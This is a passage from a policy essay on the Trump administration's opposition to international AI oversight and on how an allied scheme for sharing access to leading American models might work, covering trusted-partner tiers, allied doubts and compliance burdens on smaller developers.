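Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that President Trump rejects worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". At the UN he called fears about AI a "hoax" and promised to resist attempts to rein in the technology. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that a White House official had already said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. According to Butcher, the president's position is that American developers should largely police themselves.

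This is a serious obstacle for Britain's compact and for any international agency. American companies build the leading closed models, so a global body would give countries without such companies a say over American products. The objection is weaker against a short list of allies. The administration already runs a trusted partner programme and has agreed to an incident channel with China, so it accepts some standing arrangements when it controls the terms or expects a direct benefit. Its position also shifted in the autumn, when its task force said developers must report security incidents.

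A more practical argument for deciding case by case is that officials can respond to a partner's weak security or its ties to a rival without first amending an agreement, and can correct mistakes quickly. But this flexibility mainly benefits Washington, and it leaves users in allied countries, such as a hospital in Lyon, unsure whether they will have the model next month. A sharing scheme could let officials suspend a partner in an emergency but require them to give a reason and an end date.

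Some of the doubts come from the allies' side. Al Majalla points out that tiers of trusted countries would give Washington new leverage and divide the West into those with broad, limited or no access. Bitter finds that the other G7 members want both independence from American AI and cooperation on it. A good access scheme could weaken the case for spending billions on European models, and Europe would regret that if the access later ended. But refusing a scheme would not avoid the hierarchy, because countries had unequal access throughout 2026, usually without a published reason.

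Rules can also protect the companies already ahead. Al Majalla notes that large developers can afford tests, audits and monitoring more easily than small ones. A scheme that covered only models above a high danger threshold would spare most small developers, but Cohere or Mistral might still struggle to join if membership required dozens of separate national reviews. Members could reduce that burden by accepting one another's test results.

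The US government could try sharing access by naming one allied government a trusted partner for one model and a fixed period. The review framework is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would allow this.
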